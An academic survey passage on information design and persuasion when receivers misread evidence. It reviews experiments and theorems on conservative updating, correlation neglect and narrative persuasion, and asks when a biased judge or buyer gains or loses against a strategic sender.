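Receivers also reacted to the colour named in the message. When the correct posterior was at least 1/2, they guessed red 62 percent of the time after a message labelled "red" and 38 percent after one labelled "blue". When it was below 1/2, they guessed red 21 percent of the time after "red" and 5 percent after "blue". A receiver with a distortion function would ignore the label. Some subjects apparently took the labels at face value, although the sliders showed how uninformative the labels could be.

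Fréchette and colleagues calculate that a sender facing such an audience should send more accurate evidence than the standard solution recommends. They estimate that he should report "red" for 37 percent of blue balls instead of 50 percent, so that a Bayesian receiver who sees a "red" report would put the probability of red at 0.57. The theory similarly implies that a prosecutor who is unsure how a judge errs should send more accurate evidence. Revealing part of the truth also remained better for the sender than revealing all or none of it.

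Fréchette and colleagues also fitted the quantal response model. For full commitment with free messages, they estimate β, the receiver's reliability, at about 1.7, far below the values of 10 and 100 used earlier for the judge. At 1.7, a receiver certain that the ball was red would still guess blue 16 percent of the time. Part of this apparent randomness comes from pooling people with different cutoffs. For about 83 percent of receivers, a personal cutoff fits better than assuming that they guess red with a probability equal to the posterior.

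In a further treatment with 72 subjects, a correct guess of "red" paid only 67 cents, which raised a Bayesian receiver's cutoff to 3/4. In theory, a more demanding receiver gets better evidence. Fréchette and colleagues compared the average correct posterior when the ball was red with the average when it was blue. The difference should have risen from 0.25 to 0.63, but it rose only from 0.30 to 0.42. Many senders adapted, but a sizeable minority kept using signals that suited the old cutoff and could not persuade a Bayesian receiver at the new one.

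### Evidence that is repeated, withheld or irrelevant

Experiments on correlation neglect usually leave out the sender and test only how people combine reports. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked subjects to estimate an unknown number from the signals of several computers. One computer reported directly. Each of the others went through an intermediary, who averaged its signal with that of the first computer. Suppose the four signals are 40, 10, 20 and 30, so that the best estimate is about 25. The subject sees 40, 25, 30 and 35. If she averages these reports, her estimate is 32.5, because the first signal has a weight of 5/8 instead of 1/4. To correct this, she only needs to double each intermediary's report and subtract 40, which recovers the original signals, and then average all four.

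Many subjects, but not all, failed to correct for the repeated signal. Most had the arithmetic skills to do so, and drawing their attention to the repetition improved their estimates considerably. These results fit the receiver in Levy and colleagues' model and suggest that a warning would weaken the sender's power over her. The full manipulation theorem also requires many signals with carefully arranged disagreements, which this experiment did not test.

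Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested Grossman and Milgrom's prediction of full disclosure. The 2019 version of *Rules and Commitment in Communication* summarises their results: receivers were not sceptical enough of silence, and senders withheld more as a result, as the model with some naive buyers predicts. Field studies of nutrition labels and restaurant hygiene grades also found incomplete disclosure.

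Receivers in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment handled silence better than receivers in ordinary disclosure games. At equal posteriors, they responded similarly to a blank message from a sender who could not lie and to the message "red" from a sender who could. This may be because the experiment showed them the sender's rule for staying silent, which receivers in those other games have to guess. If so, people can interpret a blank message well enough once they know the sender's strategy, but have trouble working out that strategy.

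*Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experiment in which a researcher can use private information to choose a favourable sample before an evaluator decides whether to approve the result. Researchers, but not evaluators, behaved as the theory predicted, and researchers always gained from being able to manipulate the sample.

Receivers do sometimes think about the sender's motives, and this can hurt the sender. Psychologists have found that a weak argument for a claim may make people believe it less. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, explain this with a model in which the listener assumes that a persuader would use his strongest evidence. If a prosecutor presents only a smudged footprint, the listener concludes that he has nothing better. The model predicts that weak evidence backfires only when people expect the speaker to try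 to persuade them, and it fitted their experimental data better than the alternatives. Like Milgrom's buyer, and unlike the naive buyers in the disclosure game, these listeners draw conclusions from missing evidence.

The direction of people's updating errors is less settled than the theory's examples may suggest. Benjamin's 2019 review of experiments on probability judgement found that people usually infer too little from evidence and give too little weight to base rates. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* cites evidence that behaviour in persuasion tasks approximately follows a linear rule, which includes conservative updating as one case. In other settings people overreact to evidence.

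Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, found a further error that few of the models allow for. Their subjects tried to work out which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts, and reported a probability after each clue. They knew how likely each kind of clue was, depending on which suspect was guilty. Some clues named a suspect and were evidence. Others gave true details of the investigation that were equally likely whoever was guilty, so they should not have changed the reported probability. A second group read the same story with the irrelevant details replaced by an explicit message that there was no new information. A third group solved the same problem with coloured balls drawn from one of two urns, where white balls were uninformative.

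| After a message that carried no evidence | Story with irrelevant clues | Story with "no information" messages | Balls from an urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects changed their reported belief | 76.3% of the time | 61.7% | 63.6% |
| Average size of the change | 0.142 | 0.051 | 0.103 |
| Share of subjects who fit a rule of resetting to 0.5 | 36.7% | 8.9% | 21.6% |
| Share who fit a rule of leaving the belief unchanged | 46.9% | 83.0% | 65.5% |

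Many subjects who had been fairly sure of one suspect went back to exactly 0.5 after an irrelevant clue, as if they had forgotten the earlier evidence. No distortion function can describe this. An irrelevant clue, a white ball and a notice of no news all have a likelihood ratio of 1, so de Clippel and Zhang's condition requires the same response to all three.

The experiment also supports the suspicion that real judges would not drift towards conviction while reading blank reports, even though a model of base-rate neglect predicts a drift towards even odds. Openly empty messages rarely caused a reset, whereas true but irrelevant details did. Suppose 37 percent of judges went to 0.5 after any such detail, whatever they had believed before. The prosecutor could then run his usual investigation, add an irrelevant detail whenever it cleared the defendant, and win about 75 cases in 100 instead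 of 60. This is an upper estimate, because real resets are less regular, and a judge who started at 0.3 might go back to 0.3 instead. Albertazzi and colleagues stress that a sender who wants to prevent a decision can also use irrelevant details to keep people undecided, without saying anything false that a fact-checker could correct.

Earlier studies disagree about how people respond to uninformative evidence. According to Albertazzi and colleagues, Troutman and Shanteau (1977) found that judgements moved towards 0.5, LaBella and Koehler (2004) found that people largely ignored neutral evidence when they revised their beliefs step by step, and Kieren and Weber (2025) found that people shifted their beliefs in whichever direction the uninformative signal seemed to point.

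### Which explanations people accept

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, people adopt the explanation that best fits the data. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, tested this with subjects who played investors and financial advisers. Both see whether a company succeeded or failed in each of ten years and know that it changed its chief executive once. The investor estimates the chance of success under the current chief executive. The adviser sends the investor a story that gives the year of the change and the chance of success before and after it. Some advisers earn more if the investor's estimate is high, some if it is low, and some if it is accurate. The investor does not know which kind she has.

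Only the third part of the story matters to the investor, so an adviser can adjust the other two to make his claim more plausible. To exaggerate the current executive's record, for example, he can say the executive took over just before a run of good years and lower the earlier chance of success to match.

The stories moved investors' estimates in the direction the advisers wanted, even when investors knew that the adviser had no information beyond the public record. Better-fitting stories moved them further. Barron and Fries also varied the fit themselves and found that increasing it made investors more likely to believe a story. Advisers anticipated this and limited their exaggeration to keep the fit high. When they faced a rival story that fitted well, they improved the fit of their own and exaggerated less.

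In one part of the experiment, investors saw a story invented by another subject next to the process that had produced the data, and had to pick the one closer to the truth. They picked the invented story 49 percent of the time. An adviser who cared only about fit could always find a story that fit the past data at least as well as the true process. But advisers also wanted to move the estimate, so their stories fit somewhat less well than they could have, and investors did not always choose the better-fitting story.

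Barron and Fries tried three ways to protect investors: telling them what the adviser was paid for, giving them a nudge, and giving them private information. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. The failure of disclosure is a problem for regulators who rely on it. It is consistent with Schwartzstein and Sunderam's assumption that receivers ignore motives, but harder to reconcile with the weak evidence effect, which depends on listeners thinking about motives. Investors who know that an adviser is biased may still lack a better story of their own. In 2025 Barron and Fries registered further treatments that record investors' beliefs before they hear a story and disclose the adviser's incentives in every round.

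Researchers later studied how people choose among several models. A Bayesian would average the models, giving more weight to those that fit better. According to *Causal Persuasion*, Aina and Schneider (2026) found that people do not weight models by fit in this way, and that many rely only on the best-fitting one. This difference can change a verdict, as it did for the judge who heard the prosecutor's story about three negative tests.

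People who rely on one model are also more easily swayed by their own wishes than people who average several, a question that *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) studies in the laboratory. Suppose one model has a fit of 0.40 and implies a 0.2 probability of guilt, while another has a fit of 0.38 and implies 0.7. Someone who averages them, weighted by fit, arrives at 0.44. If she wants the defendant to be guilty and so overrates the second model's fit by a tenth, she moves only to 0.46. Someone with the same bias who adopts the better-fitting model jumps from 0.2 to 0.7, because the second model now seems to fit better.

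Real advisers usually supply facts and interpretation together. A team at the University of California, San Diego, has registered *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, which separately varies the sender's private information and the sender's chance to explain public data. It is due to run until the end of 2026.

### Whether mistakes carry over between tasks

A prosecutor who learns a judge's χ from past verdicts needs it to stay the same in the next case, and the experiments give little reason to expect that. In Albertazzi and colleagues' study, the share of subjects whose rule left beliefs unchanged after uninformative messages ranged from 47 to 83 percent across versions with identical probabilities but different wording. In Fréchette and colleagues' main treatments, one cutoff explained every guess for 55 percent of receivers when senders could not lie, but for only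 24 percent when they could. In the treatment closest to cheap talk, every receiver who departed from the Bayesian benchmark was gullible, whereas other treatments also had many sceptics. These comparisons are all between different groups of people, so one person's mistakes may be more stable than the averages suggest.

Confusion about the rules explains some failures, mostly on the sender's side. Nguyen's senders improved with fewer options and more feedback. When Fréchette and colleagues removed a redundant third message, the share of strategies they could classify only as noise fell from 21 to 13 percent. But average behaviour changed little, and receivers responded to evidence much as before. The receivers' cutoffs therefore seem to reflect habits or preferences more than difficulty with the instructions.

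In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) instructed language models to update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, Grether's rule, conservative updating or similar rules. The models then acted as the receiver, the court, in criminal trials from the Old Bailey in London. Large models could follow the rules approximately, but small ones could not until the researchers trained them. Training brought the small models' beliefs 26.5 percent closer to the prescribed ones on parameter values outside the training range. Models of every size convicted more often when the strongest evidence of guilt came first, even when told to follow Bayes' rule, under which the order should not matter.

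Cheng and colleagues also estimated α and β for the courts in 446 historical sessions, covering 56,623 cases. The stronger models matched the real verdicts about 5 to 9 percent better when given these estimates than when given only a description of a judge's character. The estimates had an advantage over the descriptions because they were derived from the courts' own verdicts. Two parameters can therefore summarise a court's habits, but many combinations of prior, payoffs and updating rule lead to the same verdicts, and the trial records don't include anyone's beliefs.

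## What information is worth to a receiver who misreads it

In laboratory experiments, some receivers needed too much evidence to change their minds and others too little, but the two mistakes are not equally harmful. Blackwell's guarantee that more information never makes a receiver worse off applies to neither kind, because someone who misreads evidence cannot tell when to ignore it.

### When a signal is worse than nothing

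Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, gives a simple example in which a signal harms a receiver who overreacts to it. Two states are equally likely. The receiver can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and win 20 in the good state or lose 30 in the bad one, so she should accept only if she thinks the good state has a probability of at least 0.6. She first sees one of two messages. One arrives only in the bad state. The other arrives with probability 8/9 and should raise her belief in the good state to 9/16, or about 0.56. A Bayesian declines the bet after either message and gets 0, as she would without the signal. A receiver who overreacts to the second message, raising her belief to 0.625, accepts the bet and loses 1.875 on average each time, or about 1.67 averaged over both messages.

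The loss has no upper limit. In *The Perils of Overreaction*, von Beringe and Whitmeyer (2024) imagine an opponent who wants a person to lose as much as possible. He knows which signal she will see and how she misreads it, but not which message she received. Suppose a judge counts evidence double (β = 2 in Grether's rule) and sees the forensic test. A positive result raises her probability of guilt to 0.94, when it should be 0.72. The opponent offers a bet that pays 1 if the defendant is guilty and costs 4 if he is innocent. The bet breaks even when the probability of guilt is 0.8, so a Bayesian would reject it after either result, but this judge accepts it after a positive one and then loses 0.40 on average. The opponent can raise the stakes as much as he likes without changing her decision.

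A sender cannot make a receiver lose on average if she underreacts, meaning that her belief always stops somewhere between the prior and the correct posterior. Suppose she accepts a bet that she should refuse given the evidence. The bet's value is linear in her belief, so if it looks good at her diluted belief and bad at the correct one, it looks better still at the prior. The bet is therefore good on average over all messages, and she accepts it after every message that makes it truly favourable, so her gains at least cover her losses. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer suggest that this protection may be why people in experiments usually infer too little.

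### Some information and better information

An underreacting person never does worse with a signal than without one, but she may do worse with a more informative signal than with a less informative one. Suppose the person facing Whitmeyer's bet moves only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. One signal takes the correct posterior to 0 a third of the time and to 3/4 otherwise. After the second message, her belief is 5/8, so she accepts the bet, and she earns 5 on average from the signal. A more informative signal splits the second message into two equally frequent ones, with correct posteriors of 5/8 and 7/8. She should accept after both. But when the correct posterior is 5/8, her belief is only 9/16, so she declines and her average earnings fall to 4.58.

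An updating rule is *Blackwell-monotone* if a more informative signal never lowers the receiver's true expected payoff in any decision. It is *strictly* Blackwell-monotone if, in addition, every improvement in the signal helps her in at least one decision. Whitmeyer proves that among rules with a distortion function, only Bayes' rule is strictly Blackwell-monotone. Under conservative updating, Grether's rule and every other non-Bayesian divisible rule, some improvement in the signal therefore either lowers her payoff in some decision or helps her in none.

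The proof plots the person's true expected payoff, given the actions she actually takes, against the correct posterior. Better information always helps her exactly when this graph is convex for every decision problem. If her belief jumps at some point, as a coarse receiver's may, her payoff jumps too in some decision problem, and a convex function cannot jump in the interior of its domain.

With two states, one other kind of rule passes the weaker test. A person with *extreme-belief aversion* updates correctly up to some limit, say 0.9, and stays at 0.9 however strong the evidence. Beyond the limit she keeps taking the action that is best at 0.9, so her payoff follows a straight line that touches the Bayesian graph at that point, and her payoff graph is still convex. She fails the strict test because she treats evidence that warrants 0.95 the same as evidence that warrants 0.99. With three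 or more states, the only exceptions are rules that ignore nearly all evidence.

The results above evaluate payoffs at the correct posterior. If one instead evaluates each decision at the belief the person holds when she makes it, better information always helps her under any rule that multiplies the correct posterior by a constant and adds a fixed term. Conservative updating is such a rule, so a conservative person may be satisfied with a more detailed report that lowered her expected payoff at the correct posterior.

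### Which bias is worse

Frick, Iijima and Ishii (2021), in *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning*, call one bias less harmful than another if it gives a higher true expected payoff in every decision. For a single message, it is enough that the belief under the first bias always lies between the correct posterior and the belief under the second.

A receiver who is worse off after one message can be better off after many. Frick and colleagues cite an experiment in which subjects learned about their own ability and raised the likelihood ratio to the power 0.27 after good news and 0.17 after bad news, where a Bayesian would use 1 for both. A person who used 0.17 for both would misread bad news as much as the subjects do and good news more, so she would be worse off after one message. But she would underreact to both in the same proportion, so good and bad news would cancel when they should,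 whereas the subjects slowly drift towards a flattering view of themselves.

Frick and colleagues measure this drift with an index of how unlikely a run of messages is to leave the person unable to tell the two states apart. If each message is right 80 percent of the time, then by this index each further message eventually cuts a Bayesian's chance of a wrong decision by 20 percent. The person who uses 0.17 for everything matches that rate. For the subjects, the cut is about 9 percent. In the long run, a bias that weakens or strengthens all evidence by the same power does less harm, however large it is, than even a tiny bias of any other kind. Partisan bias, which tilts every message towards the same state, does more harm the stronger it is, regardless of how many messages the person sees.

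### When the prosecutor chooses the evidence

These comparisons hold the signal fixed, in which case a judge with χ = 0.1 does at least as well as one with χ = 0.2 in every decision. If the prosecutor knows the judge and designs the evidence for her, the more conservative judge (χ = 0.2) does better, with 75.5 correct verdicts in 100 against 72.6. The table gives the prosecutor's best result against each kind of judge when 30 defendants in 100 are guilty.

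| Judge | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Sees no evidence | 0 | 70 |
| Updates correctly | 60 | 70 |
| Prior of 0.4 | 76.7 | 53.3 |
| Rounds to quarters | 80 | 50 |
| Counts two copies as independent | 75.8 | 54.2 |
| Prior of 0.2 | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.2 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Conservative, χ = 5/7 | 30 | 100 |
| Conservative, χ above 5/7 | 0 | 70 |

In every row where the prosecutor gets any convictions, convictions and correct verdicts add up to 130. He gets all 30 guilty defendants convicted in these rows, so each conviction beyond 30 is of an innocent person and reduces the judge's correct verdicts by one.

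The number of convictions depends only on t, the correct posterior at which the judge starts to convict. The prosecutor wins 30/t cases per 100, so the judge is right 130 − 30/t times. A judge who updates correctly has t = 0.5 and is right 70 times. A mistake that lowers t lets the prosecutor convict defendants who are more likely innocent than guilty. If the mistake raises t instead, he has to flag fewer innocent people, and the judge is right more often as t rises to 1, where his best strategy is to reveal the truth. If even proof of guilt falls slightly short of persuading her, she acquits everyone and is again right 70 times.

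The judge gains or loses because the prosecutor adjusts to her. If he assumed that every judge updated correctly and ran the standard investigation once, judges who need too little evidence would convict the same 60 defendants as a Bayesian, and judges who need too much would acquit everyone. Every judge would be right in 70 of 100 cases.

### A buyer who expects the worst

Joel Sobel observed that a cognitive bias need not make a receiver worse off, and that harmless biases might survive evolution. De Clippel and Zhang explore this idea in a model of a firm that sells to one consumer. The consumer's belief about how well the product suits her is a weighted average of the correct posterior and a fixed belief, with weight χ on the fixed belief.

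Suppose, as with the car buyer earlier, that quality is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 and that not buying is worth 0.75 to her. If m is the average quality under her fixed belief, she buys when the correct estimate of quality is at least

(0.75 − χm) ÷ (1 − χ).

The seller does best by telling her only whether quality is above a cutoff, which he sets so that the average quality above it just meets her requirement.

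| Buyer's fixed belief | χ | Seller recommends cars above | Sales per 100 | Buyer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality is 1 | 0.1 | 0.44 | 56 | 0.735 |
| None (Bayesian) | 0 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.750 |
| Quality averages 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 39 | 0.772 |
| Quality averages 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 25 | 0.781 |
| Quality averages 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.93 | 7 | 0.765 |
| Quality averages 0.25 | above 1/3 | No car | 0 | 0.750 |

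A Bayesian buyer buys too many cars, because the seller recommends as many poor ones as she will tolerate. If she is biased against the product, he has to raise the quality cutoff for the cars he recommends. At χ = 0.2 he recommends exactly the cars she ought to buy.

As the buyer becomes very suspicious, her gain shrinks gradually, whereas the judge's keeps growing until it suddenly vanishes. The judge faces only two states, guilty and innocent, so raising the standard of proof can only remove wrongful convictions. But the seller has cars of every quality, and he must stop recommending some good ones to satisfy a very suspicious buyer.

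### Conservative receivers are safe from a single message

The judge and the buyer each face one particular sender, but *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* proves a result that holds whatever the sender wants and however many states and actions there are. A receiver who updates conservatively is never worse off with a signal than without one.

To see why, suppose a message makes her give up the action that is best at her prior. The new action's advantage over the old one is linear in belief, and it is zero or negative at the prior and zero or positive at her diluted belief. The correct posterior lies further along the line from the prior through her diluted belief, so the advantage there is at least as large as she thinks.

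The guarantee covers only one message, but a prosecutor may send more. When he orders a further test on defendants whom the first investigation cleared, the judge with χ = 0.2 convicts about 1.9 more innocent people and is right 73.6 times instead of 75.5. She still does better than the 70 she would get right alone.

A conservative receiver does not always want the sender to know how conservative she is. The judge with χ = 0.2 does, because a prosecutor who thought she was Bayesian would bring evidence that she rejects. But in the same paper's example with three actions, one of them risky, a receiver with χ = 2/3 earns 0.30 from a sender who thinks she is Bayesian and 0.25 from one who knows her χ. The mistaken sender supplies strong evidence, hoping she will take the risky action. She takes the cautious one instead, with better information than the informed sender would have given her.

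### Who pays for misread messages

A judge who knows that she sometimes mistakes one message for the other loses nothing by it. Sun shows that if she does not know, the direction of the errors matters. Suppose she reads "guilty" as "innocent" one time in ten and never the reverse. She then convicts 54 defendants instead of 60 but is still right 70 times, because the defendants she acquits through misreading are as likely to be innocent as guilty. If she instead reads "innocent" as "guilty" one time in ten, she convicts 64 defendants. The four extra are all innocent, so she is right only 66 times.

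This harm is greatest when few defendants are guilty. If one defendant in ten is guilty and the judge misreads either message one time in ten, the prosecutor wins 26 cases in 100, compared with 20 if she never misread. The judge is right in 82 cases, but would be right in 90 if she acquitted everyone. When guilt is rare, most messages are "innocent", so she has more of them to misread as "guilty".

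Sun applies the result to voters who misjudge a minority politician's record. Reducing errors against the politician raises the chance of election and brings it closer to what it would be if voters read the record correctly. Adding errors in the politician's favour also raises the chance of election if voters are unaware of them, but it lowers the average quality of those elected.

### Where demanding too much stops helping

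The judge with χ = 0.7 is right 99 times in 100 when the prosecutor designs the evidence for her. With an ordinary forensic test that isn't tailored to her, a positive result raises her belief in guilt only to 0.43, so she acquits everyone and is right 70 times in 100, while a correct updater would be right 81 times. Her caution helps her only when the sender needs her agreement and can produce stronger evidence to get it.

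A wrong prior also protects a receiver in only one direction. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants are guilty, so a judge without evidence does best to convict everyone, and a defence lawyer designs the investigation. A judge who puts the rate of guilt at 0.6 underestimates it by 0.1, the same error that helped her against the prosecutor. She now acquits too easily and is right in 53.3 cases out of 100 instead of 70. Von Beringe and Whitmeyer note that with two states and two messages, someone with a wrong prior always overreacts to one of the messages. A receiver who updates conservatively never overreacts, so the guarantee for conservative updating covers every sender.

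A high standard of proof does not help a judge who lets the prosecutor explain the evidence after the fact, because the prosecutor can then make weak evidence look strong.

### Debiasing, disclosure and repetition

Training a judge to update correctly helps her if her mistake made her easy to persuade. The judge who rounds to quarters would go from 50 correct verdicts to 70, but the judge with a prior of 0.2 would drop from 82.5 to 70. Partial training can be better than complete training. If a course reduced a judge's χ from 0.9 to 0.7, her correct verdicts against this prosecutor would rise from 70 to 99, and a second course that removed the bias would bring them back to 70. Whether to correct a bias therefore depends on where the person's evidence comes from. If most of it comes from laboratories and witnesses with nothing to gain, correction is the safer choice.

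Disclosure rules take the choice of evidence away from the sender. If the law made the prosecutor reveal the truth, every judge in the table would always be right, except those with χ above 5/7, who would still acquit everyone. *Inform and persuade* (2026) studies a well-meaning expert who advises someone with biased beliefs or an incomplete view of the decision. It finds that better information can do harm, but full disclosure is still the expert's best policy.

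De Clippel and Zhang's buyer shows that this does not hold for every bias. With χ = 0.2 and a fixed belief that quality averages 0.25, she earns 0.781 from the seller's bare recommendation. If he had to tell her the exact quality of every car, she would earn only 0.773, because she would mark each one down and refuse those between 0.75 and 0.875, which are worth buying. The recommendation lumps those cars together with excellent ones, so she buys them. Full disclosure would raise a Bayesian buyer's payoff from 0.750 to 0.781, and that of the buyer biased in the product's favour from 0.735 to 0.781.

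A limit on repetition also helps some receivers at the expense of others. A judge who treats two copies of a report as independent evidence is right in 54.2 cases out of 100, and a rule of one report per investigation would bring her back to 70. But a judge with χ = 0.75 never convicts on a single report. With two separate tests, each designed by the prosecutor, she convicts in 32 cases out of 100 and is right in 98, and limiting him to one test would return her to 70. A rule that barred the prosecutor from filing the same result twice but let him run new tests would protect the first judge from copies and still allow the second the evidence she needs.
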